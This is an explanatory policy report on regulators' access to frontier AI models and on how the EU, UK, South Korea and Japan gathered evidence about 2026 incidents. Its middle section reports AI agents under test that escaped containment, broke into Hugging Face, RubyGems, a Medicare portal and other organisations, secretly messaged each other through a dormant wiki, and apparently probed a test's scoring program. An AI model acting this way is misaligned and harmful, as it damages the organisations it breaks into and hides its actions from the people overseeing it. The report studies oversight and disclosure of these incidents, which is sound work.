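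Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count of 17 days without access fits the period between reports of the White House request and its withdrawal. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had already lasted about three weeks when the request became public, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it has ended.

### Did the voluntary institute do better than the regulator?

Judged by dates alone, Britain had much better access than the EU. It had Mythos Preview before the model launched in April, and it was testing Mythos 5 at least a month before ENISA was known to have it. This is the pattern one would expect if companies feared what a regulator might do with a model.

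ENISA, however, is a cybersecurity agency that wanted the model for defence, and it cannot fine Anthropic under the AI Act. Like UK AISI, it got access because the company agreed. But the Commission represented the EU in the talks, and the AI Office is part of the Commission. Anthropic may have wondered whether ENISA's findings would reach officials who could use them in a case against it. That worry would be reasonable, but there is no public evidence that it caused the delay.

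The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until 2 August, nearly four months into the five months of talks with Anthropic. ENISA's access became public 39 days later, so the new powers may have persuaded Anthropic to agree. But the American ban had also ended by then, and Anthropic had a newer Mythos model ready or nearly ready, which made sharing the old one less risky.

There is also no sign that the Office tried to use legal powers to obtain a Mythos model. In early December a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to Anthropic and OpenAI about the summer's security incidents, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Office had received written answers from the largest companies about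 their use of outside testers and their monitoring of released models. Voluntary access to a model and compulsory answers provide different kinds of evidence, so comparing how soon each body got its evidence is little help in judging which approach works better.

The restricted sale of Mythos models would have complicated a legal demand anyway, because Anthropic could have argued that giving chosen partners access to Mythos Preview did not place it on the EU market. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5 because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which the US government cleared for wider release at the end of June. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the EU, the Office could try to use that sale as grounds for requesting access to the underlying model without the safeguards, though nobody has tested this in court.

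Britain's head start probably came more from its earlier work with Anthropic than from its lack of legal powers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company had given British and American government testers direct access to its safety classifiers' scores and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. When Mythos Preview was ready, Anthropic already knew the people who would test it and had fixed flaws they had found. The company had no comparable public history with ENISA.

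UK AISI could probably also offer a secure place to test a dangerous model. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and helped review the design of the simulated network used for the December tests. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because ENISA also has security expertise and Anthropic's conditions for either body are not public.

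An advisory role may have helped Britain build this relationship. If so, Britain's lack of powers mattered indirectly, over several years. A regulator could build similar trust on technical matters, though perhaps more slowly.

### Comparing like with like

ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, soon after its release, but waited three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agency had the same legal powers in both cases, but the companies had different policies, and Mythos 5 had been under an American export ban. Either difference could explain why ENISA received GPT-6 Astra sooner.

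UK AISI received Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from Anthropic, but not Mythos 5.1. Its legal position had not changed, and it said it was talking to the company every day. The main publicly known change was that the US government had become more involved in deciding who could use the models. American policy is therefore the most likely reason UK AISI was excluded, although Anthropic has not confirmed that it acted on a government request when it released Mythos 5.1.

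Britain therefore got access through the developer's consent faster than it could have through any known legal procedure, but each new model version needed new consent. From June onwards, the developer's own government could also refuse access, and even an institute with an excellent relationship with the developer had no say in what that government allowed.

Legal authority would have solved only part of this problem. If the June ban had come after 2 August, the AI Office could have demanded access to Mythos 5, which would have forced Anthropic to disobey either the EU or the US government. The Office might have had more success requesting written test results because, as Anthropic described it, the directive suspended access to the models and did not mention documents about them. The Office could then have read what Anthropic had found, but no one in Europe could have checked it without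 access to the models.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate government-to-government guarantees of access to frontier AI and list the loss of that access on its national risk register. A treaty would bind the US government more firmly than a company's agreement with UK AISI can, but an informal understanding between governments might not last much longer than the company agreements it replaced.

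## The 2026 agent incidents: what developers disclosed and what the EU then requested

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Several governments had an interest in these incidents but learned of them at different times and through different channels. From 2 August, the EU AI Office could also require the developers to answer its questions.

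### The incidents

The best-known incident began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public three days later. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents used two OpenAI models, Boursorama reported.

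On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. The models should have been offline during the tests, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* traces the error to Irregular, an outside company that worked on the tests.

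In June an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, and the Australian government heard about it in September.

More cases came out that month. Outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another for two months in the spring, in about 18,000 posts. Other researchers linked OpenAI agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion on 9 September. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

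| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI then traced it to its agents | 5 days to disclosure, 9 days until OpenAI found the cause |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | OpenAI found it in August; Australia heard in September | About 3 months |
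| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 11 May | Outside researchers published their findings on 11 September | 4 months until the public learned of the link to OpenAI |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Several months |

### What each route added

Developers' own reports contain facts that nobody else could easily supply, such as which models took part and what went wrong in the test, but developers decide when to publish them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything. When OpenAI confirmed the incident, it said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a developer did not intend. It promised a framework, Euronews (2026) reported, and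 published one on 16 September along with further cases.

Outside researchers found incidents that the developers had not disclosed, but they could see only the traces agents had left on other people's systems. The three researchers who wrote about RubyGems believed that the agents had tried to steal users' credentials, but could not say why or whether the attempt had worked. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the service, but said they had done so for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts had succeeded, and could not determine whether AI agents had created the malicious files. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* gives all three accounts. OpenAI's records of the agents' activity would help settle the disagreement, but the researchers had no access to them.

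OpenAI let an outside evaluation group, METR, investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

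METR also explained the attacks differently, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Two weeks earlier, Help Net Security had described a model searching for test answers. A developer that believed the earlier explanation might just hide the answers better, but if METR is right, that would not address what led the agents to break out.

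But METR depended on OpenAI's permission, and an investigation of one incident cannot rule out others. The Standard reported that OpenAI kept the wiki incident secret while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

UK AISI gathered evidence by running a test itself. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, so about 8% of the runs had at least one. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%. The rate applies only to the conditions of that test, so it should not be multiplied by the number of tests that developers run. The other routes produced no comparable rate. The public knows of a handful of intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how many tests the companies ran without one.

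Running its own tests also let UK AISI investigate the July Mythos 5 incident directly, although it took about three months to publish its analysis. Testers can also cause such incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen said in a speech on 9 October that independent evaluators had lost control of agents, as had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

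Australia had the weakest position of the governments involved. It is a member of the international network of institutes, but it learned of an intrusion into its own public service about three months late. For most of that time, OpenAI itself did not know. A legal deadline would have shortened only the rest of the delay, since deadlines such as those in the EU's Code of Practice run from the time a company learns that its model was involved. Shortening the earlier part would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely or the portal's operators to notice the intrusion.

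### What the EU heard before it asked

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about the two incidents before they became public that month. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later, so it got this information without using them. The developers may still have had the AI Act in mind, because its duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025.

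OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not filed a report on RubyGems, although the Office was in contact with it about the case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI was interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, because the Hugging Face attack appeared to be the gravest of its known cases. The Act requires a report without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

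News reports conflict over whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, reported on 7 September that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The first account seems more reliable because it attributes the confirmation to a named official. Both could be right if OpenAI sent something that did not count as a formal report, but neither outlet says so.

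Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived promptly. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

The wiki shows how hard it is to write a reporting rule for this kind of event. Nobody has demonstrated that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Scientists would still want to know that agents had communicated through an unapproved channel for two months without being noticed. The Next Web identifies a further weakness in that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office discovered the wiki, and a developer cannot report an incident it has missed.

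Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

### The first formal requests

The best available date for the EU AI Office's first requests for information is 24 August, which Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August. The later date probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed them again on 1 September. The Office could have sent some letters later than others.

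The requests fell into two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security. According to Nemko Digital, the questions covered:

- protection of the models and their physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- the access that developers give to outside evaluators
- what developers do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
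- how developers monitor the use of their models after release

The third question could complement the work of an institute such as UK AISI. An institute knows which weaknesses it reported to a company, but it may not learn whether the company fixed them. The Office can ask each developer what it did and compare the answers.

The other set of questions, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had stayed out of informal compliance talks with the Office, according to Mondaq. These questions mainly serve copyright holders. The summaries might also help risk assessors learn, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on material that would help it with dangerous tasks, but only if the summaries were detailed enough.

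Reports differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Borak says more than 30 companies received questions about both safety and training, while Mondaq and Nemko Digital give that number only for the copyright set. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so some companies may have received both sets. If the number applies only to the copyright set, the security questions may have gone to far fewer companies.

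The Commission did not at first name the companies that received its requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) presents the requests as following the summer's incidents, but the reported questions also covered practices that the Office would have had reason to ask about anyway, and half of the exercise concerned copyright.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. A developer could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to the Office beforehand, which gives companies a reason to cooperate informally. However, the Office may have less comparable information about the companies that do, because they have not all answered the same written questions.

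### The October requests and the replies

On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients for the first time. She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into the two companies' agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about the Euronews article, the AI Office had judged that the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

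It is not clear which requests this judgement led to. The article quoted Virkkunen mentioning security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August questions. But according to a December Bloomberg report carried by Mint, the Commission contacted both companies in October specifically about the incidents. Most likely, the Office sent general questions in August and asked about the incidents in October. KultureGeek's report that each company received two requests partly supports this, although it gives no dates for them.

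| Request | Recipients | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security, August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft, outside evaluation, monitoring after release |
| Copyright and training data, August | More than 30 companies | Copyright compliance, summaries of training content |
| Agent incidents, October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects on European organisations, changes to risk assessments |

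The October questions suggest what the Office found lacking. Public reports about a few incidents did not tell it how many there had been in total or which ones had affected organisations in Europe. A report can explain one attack well and still omit what a regulator needs to apply its law, so "insufficient" need not mean that the companies had concealed anything. The article did not include a response from either company, and nobody has published the documents that the Office assessed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the Office was right.

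An advisory institute might have reached the same view of the disclosures. It could then have asked again or published its doubts, but the companies could have declined to answer. The Office was better placed to get answers, but it did not use that advantage quickly. About ten weeks passed between Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July and Virkkunen's naming of the two companies. METR had published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack well before then.

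Some news outlets, including Punto Informatico, called the October step an investigation. Punto Informatico also reported that the Office had acted on the scientific panel's advice. The panel's meeting on 9 October cannot have prompted the requests, because Virkkunen confirmed them the same day, but its members may have given advice earlier. Bot Mutiny, again citing Euronews, reports that the members told Virkkunen they were concerned that many incidents might go unreported, that leading developers had inadequate security, and that more capable models tended to stray further from their intended goals.

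KultureGeek reports that the Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, which would mean they took roughly six to eight weeks to answer questions sent in the first half of October. No other outlet seen here gives that date, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed in early December that both had replied and officials were assessing the answers. No source gives the deadlines for replying.

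The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Publicly, it said it had only sent requests for information. It had not announced any fine or finding that either company had broken the law. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

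The replies have so far added nothing to the public evidence. The Commission says its rules have already forced providers to give information to regulators, but Regnier declined to provide details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. By December, a scientist writing a public assessment could cite METR's count of agents and UK AISI's rate of unsanctioned actions, but not what OpenAI or Anthropic had told the EU.

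### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies could argue that the Office had no right to investigate these incidents. The agents were under test, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He argued that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that an escape does not amount to putting a model into service. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also read the current rules as not covering the testing phase, but they consider this a dangerous gap.

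The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Regnier said that the EU could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected its internal market. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing itself, though it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The company operates globally, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

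These statements are compatible if the duties begin with training but the Office enforces them only after harm reaches the EU. The Office would then be unable to act on dangerous testing until something had gone wrong. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the more important question is how regulators can prevent such incidents. He suggests regulators might require developers to restrict models' internet access until they fix the safety problems.

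The Act's wording gives each side some support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. This favours the narrow reading, though Gori himself says only that there is no consensus. Article 55 supports the broader reading because, as KultureGeek notes, it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists loss of control among the risks that these providers must address. It would be odd to require a company to reduce the risks of development and then exempt everything that happens during development.

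But Article 55 covers only providers whose models fall under the Act, so the answer may depend on the model. The argument against the Office is strongest for a research model that OpenAI never released. It is weaker for Mythos 5, one of the three Anthropic models involved, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. Even so, if the intrusion happened before the June launch, Anthropic could say that it was still testing the model.

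The Office could also focus on the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer in the EU, which would avoid the question of whether an unreleased model is covered. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, in which they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, and the Office could ask whether they had done so for those models. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

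The dispute also explains why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. On the Commission's reading of the Act, its power to enforce depends partly on the answer. A developer that reports a European victim may therefore help establish the case against itself. An intrusion that affected only Australia might give the Office no grounds to act, even if it revealed the same weakness in the developer's controls.

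OpenAI and Anthropic answered the requests, so the courts have not had to decide whether the companies were obliged to. Answering does not mean they accept the Commission's reading, and either company could still contest that reading if fined.

### What changed in the relationship after August

Mätzler writes that supervision was "very cooperative" until the enforcement powers took effect. In his view, the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready, to have appointed an EU representative, and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

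Mätzler founded Prighter, a law firm that acts as such a representative, so he has direct experience of how the Office treats companies. He also has a commercial interest in presenting the requests as serious, because worried companies are more likely to hire a representative. His clients might also describe a period as cooperative because nobody could fine them during it.

Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives a similar account of the year before August, saying that the Office focused on supporting companies, receiving information from them and holding what it called technical compliance dialogues. Both accounts come from law firms with business clients, which are not independent of industry, but they are consistent with the Commission's statements about close contact with developers.

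The companies that cooperated before August knew that enforcement was coming. When OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July, its officials would soon be able to demand the same information. This cooperation therefore does not show how the companies would have treated a body whose role would always be advisory.

The Commission's tone changed after August, and in mid-September a spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment. An incomplete answer could now also lead to a fine. Other proceedings added to the pressure. A non-profit sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, in a case that OpenAI called completely without merit, and on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, as Bot Mutiny notes from an Axios report. A frank answer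 to one authority might therefore help another authority, or a private opponent in court.

There is little sign that companies began to disclose less. OpenAI published its reporting framework and more cases in September, and Anthropic and Google disclosed new incidents the same month. But outside researchers and journalists had exposed several incidents by then, and politicians were paying much more attention, so these disclosures may have had little to do with the EU's powers. A better test would be whether companies told the Office about near misses and weaknesses as readily after August as before, but the Office has not published figures on this.

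Informal contact continued alongside the formal requests. Regnier said in September that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI beyond the incident report on the wiki. The Commission was also talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the secure test environments it was building. If it opens proceedings, it will be preparing a case against both companies while working with them on how to test their models.

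## South Korea and Japan: institutes that advise while ministries hold the powers

The EU AI Office works with developers on testing while it gathers evidence that it could use against them. South Korea and Japan each divide these jobs between an AI safety institute, which studies models but cannot punish anyone, and other parts of government, which hold the legal powers. This resembles American aviation, where NASA collects pilots' reports and the FAA enforces the rules.

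### What South Korea's ministry can demand

The Ministry of Science and ICT opened South Korea's institute in November 2024. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with 24 companies, universities and research bodies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. The institute had no statute of its own at first. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026.

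Article 12 of the act, which covers the institute (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), gives it a legal basis for assessing safety and trustworthiness, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The think tank ITIF proposed amending the article to broaden the institute's mandate so that it could evaluate systems already in use (*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, 2025).

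The ministry holds the powers over companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 32 requires a company whose AI system exceeds a set threshold of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the ministry its results. The act covers work done abroad if it affects South Korea's market or users. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country, who can submit these results for them.

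If the ministry suspects a breach, Article 40 lets it demand data, inspect a company's premises and examine its records. It can then order the company to stop and correct the practice. The ministry can go further here than the EU AI Office, which has no power to enter premises when it investigates a model. However, the Future of Privacy Forum mentions no Korean power to test a model. The ministry might argue that its power to demand data extends to the model itself, but the EU's AI Act expressly provides for access to a model, including its source code.

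The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, more than 700 times as much. In the invented example from the section on aviation and nuclear power, disclosing a flaw cost a company €200 million and being caught hiding it cost €600 million. If the penalty were a Korean fine instead, the company would save money by hiding the flaw even if it were certain to be caught. An order to suspend a service could cost far more than the fine, but the fine for defying such an order is also capped at 30 million won.

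Lawyers' summaries differ on whether the ministry can fine a company for refusing an inspection. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusal among the grounds for a fine, while the Future of Privacy Forum lists only three grounds: defying an order, failing to tell users about AI, and failing to appoint a representative. If the shorter list is right, a company could refuse an inspection and be fined only if it then disobeyed an order.

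The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. Officials intended the delay to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", as quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*. A worrying result from a company's internal tests would not normally fall under the exception, because nobody would have been hurt yet.

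The ministry also has reasons to be lenient with companies after the delay ends. The same act requires it to promote the AI industry by supporting data centres, training data and start-ups. Park (2026) argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry wanted the law partly to extend its own authority into AI, and then used its rule-making power to narrow the law's scope. He adds that the Korean government listened carefully to American technology companies partly because it wanted to keep access to their best models.

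### How a finding could travel from the institute to the ministry

The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the Korean act describes no protection for what developers tell the institute similar to the protection NASA's reporting system gives pilots.

A developer might tell the ministry that its AI agents stay within their limits, and the institute might then find in a test that they do not. The ministry could treat that finding as grounds for suspicion, open an investigation under Article 40 and demand the developer's own records. It would not need to use the institute's report as evidence. A promise that the ministry would never cite the report would therefore give the developer little protection, unless the promise also barred the ministry from opening an investigation because of the report.

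Under the draft decree implementing the act, the ministry could skip an investigation if it already had sufficient data or evidence, The Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry said general laws on administrative investigations and public complaints would govern what counts as sufficient. A detailed test report from the institute might qualify.

Article 39 of the act also lets the ministry delegate authority and entrust tasks to others, and the decree provides for bodies such as the institute to carry out work on safety and trust. If the ministry asked the institute to review the risk assessments that companies must submit, the institute would get a useful new source of data. But it would also be helping to check compliance with the law, so developers would have less reason to treat it as a purely scientific partner.

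### What South Korea has obtained from developers

The ministry has dealt with American developers directly as well as through the institute. It signed a memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025 on the AI industry, public services and training skilled workers, according to LatestLY's *South Korea in Early Talks with Anthropic on AI Cooperation* (2026). Safety was not among the listed subjects.

In May 2026 the ministry joined OpenAI's Government & Trust Agency Collaboration, a programme for public bodies, and said it had secured access to the company's latest models. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* describes the purpose as dealing with new security threats from AI. Such access may help officials protect Korean networks, but it may not let them test a model before release or publish what they find.

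The institute signed its own memorandum with OpenAI in June. The two sides agreed to share methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). They also planned a safety assessment method that accounts for the Korean language and Korean society. They left the details to a later meeting, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

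An agreement with Anthropic followed on 18 June. The ministry signed it, but the institute is to work on evaluating models and agents. The plans include attacking autonomous agents to find their weaknesses, testing for misuse in Korean, and quickly sharing information about cyber threats (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026, *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*).

When the two sides agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models, nobody in South Korea could use the two most advanced ones, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the American ban on foreign access was still in force. Four days earlier, Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, had reported calls for the country to build its own models and to use its position in chip manufacturing as leverage.

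None of these announcements names a model that the institute has tested, promises it access to a model before release, or gives terms for publishing results. Nor does the 2024 agreement with 24 Korean organisations, as reported. Agreements often leave such details to later talks, so the institute may have received models since then without saying so, but a scientific assessor cannot cite tests that have not been described publicly.

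The results of tests in Korean would be worth publishing, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and British and American tests could miss this. The institute could report how often a model complies with dangerous requests in Korean while keeping their wording secret. It would need little confidential data, because it could test the version that Korean customers use.

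### Japan's law without fines

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in 2025. The act's stated purpose is to promote AI research and use, and it has no chapter on penalties. Park classifies it as "soft law", which relies on guidance and cooperation.

Article 7 requires businesses that use AI, including those that offer AI products and services, to cooperate with government measures under the act. Under Article 16, the government must gather information about AI, analyse cases in which its improper use has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on what it learns. A company that declined a request for information would breach its legal duty to cooperate, but the act sets no fine for this. The government could still criticise the company publicly or use another applicable law, such as the one on personal data.

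The act also created the AI Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet body led by the prime minister. The headquarters directs policy across the ministries and can ask public agencies for documents and explanations. The secretariat of Japan's institute is part of one such agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which comes under the economy ministry. The headquarters could therefore ask the agency for information a developer had given the institute. Whether the agency would have to hand it over might depend on the confidentiality terms between the developer and the institute.

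The institute's director, Akiko Murakami (2026), describes it in *JAI-Trust* as a hub for information about AI safety. One of its three roles is to collect, analyse and share information early enough to prevent AI from harming people or threatening national security. This makes it a natural channel for warnings, but a developer with an embarrassing test result would want to know who else would see it.

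The institute, known as Japan AISI, signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 29 May 2026 to explore cooperation on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). The two sides agreed to exchange views on methods and on safety in particular industries. The summary does not mention access to models or to OpenAI's test results. Japan also joined OpenAI's programme for public bodies at about the same time as South Korea.

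Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), groups the institute's main work under four headings: evaluation methods and guides, rules and international standards, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. None is specifically about testing named companies' models, though the institute could have reported tests under any of them. Murakami's presentation introduced a project to build benchmarks for the safety and security of Japanese generative AI. These benchmarks could eventually produce comparable results for Japanese developers, whose models get less attention from the British and American institutes.

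| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the legal powers | Ministry of Science and ICT | The government as a whole, with policy led by a cabinet headquarters |
| Power to obtain information | Can demand data and inspect premises | Can investigate and rely on companies' duty to cooperate |
| Maximum fine under the AI law | 30 million won (about $21,000) | None |
| The institute's 2026 memorandum with OpenAI | Evaluation methods, benchmarks and Korean-language assessment | Exchange of views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity |
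| Access to models under that memorandum | None announced | None announced |

### Whether the separation makes developers more open

So far there is no sign that developers value keeping the institute separate from the regulator. When Anthropic signed its agreement with the Korean ministry, Chris Ciauri, who runs its international business, said that South Korea was one of its most important markets in the region and that working with like-minded government bodies was central to how the company operates. Asia Today's *글로벌 AI 안전 동맹 추진”…앤트로픽과 ‘맞손’ 잡은 과기부* (2026) quotes no remark from him about the separation. Anthropic also signed with the regulator, which it might have avoided if the separation mattered much to it.

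Ciauri's mention of the market suggests a simpler, commercial reason for Anthropic to cooperate. South Korea ranked seventh out of 116 countries in Claude use relative to working-age population, according to LatestLY, and Anthropic opened its Seoul office the day before the agreement was announced.

Developers do care about the ministry's powers and what it might demand of them. According to Park, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry in 2025 to clarify how its powers of investigation would work and to simplify reporting. By Park's account, the group did not ask for limits on what the institute could pass to the ministry, which would have been the obvious request if its members had been relying on the institute to keep their secrets.

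OpenAI's conduct is also little evidence that companies share access and information only with bodies that cannot punish them. It gave the Korean ministry access to its latest models in May. The institute's memorandum a month later covered methods and technical information. Japan, whose AI law has no fines, joined the same programme at the same time as the ministry. But the ministry's access was for security work, and the institute may be able to use it too.

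Developers may have had little to fear from regulators, and so little need for institutes that were separate from them. In 2026 the Korean ministry was mostly not investigating or fining anyone, and even its maximum fine would be trivial for a large developer. Japan's act has no fines. A developer that told either institute about a flaw would probably worry more about rivals, journalists or American prosecutors, and the separation does not protect it from them.

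South Korea's delay on investigating companies may end as early as January 2027. Developers would then have more reason to ask what the institute tells the ministry, and written limits on what it can share would be easier to agree before the first dispute than during it. These limits would not secure access to the newest American models, which depends partly on decisions in Washington that the Korean government can't change by reorganising its own agencies.
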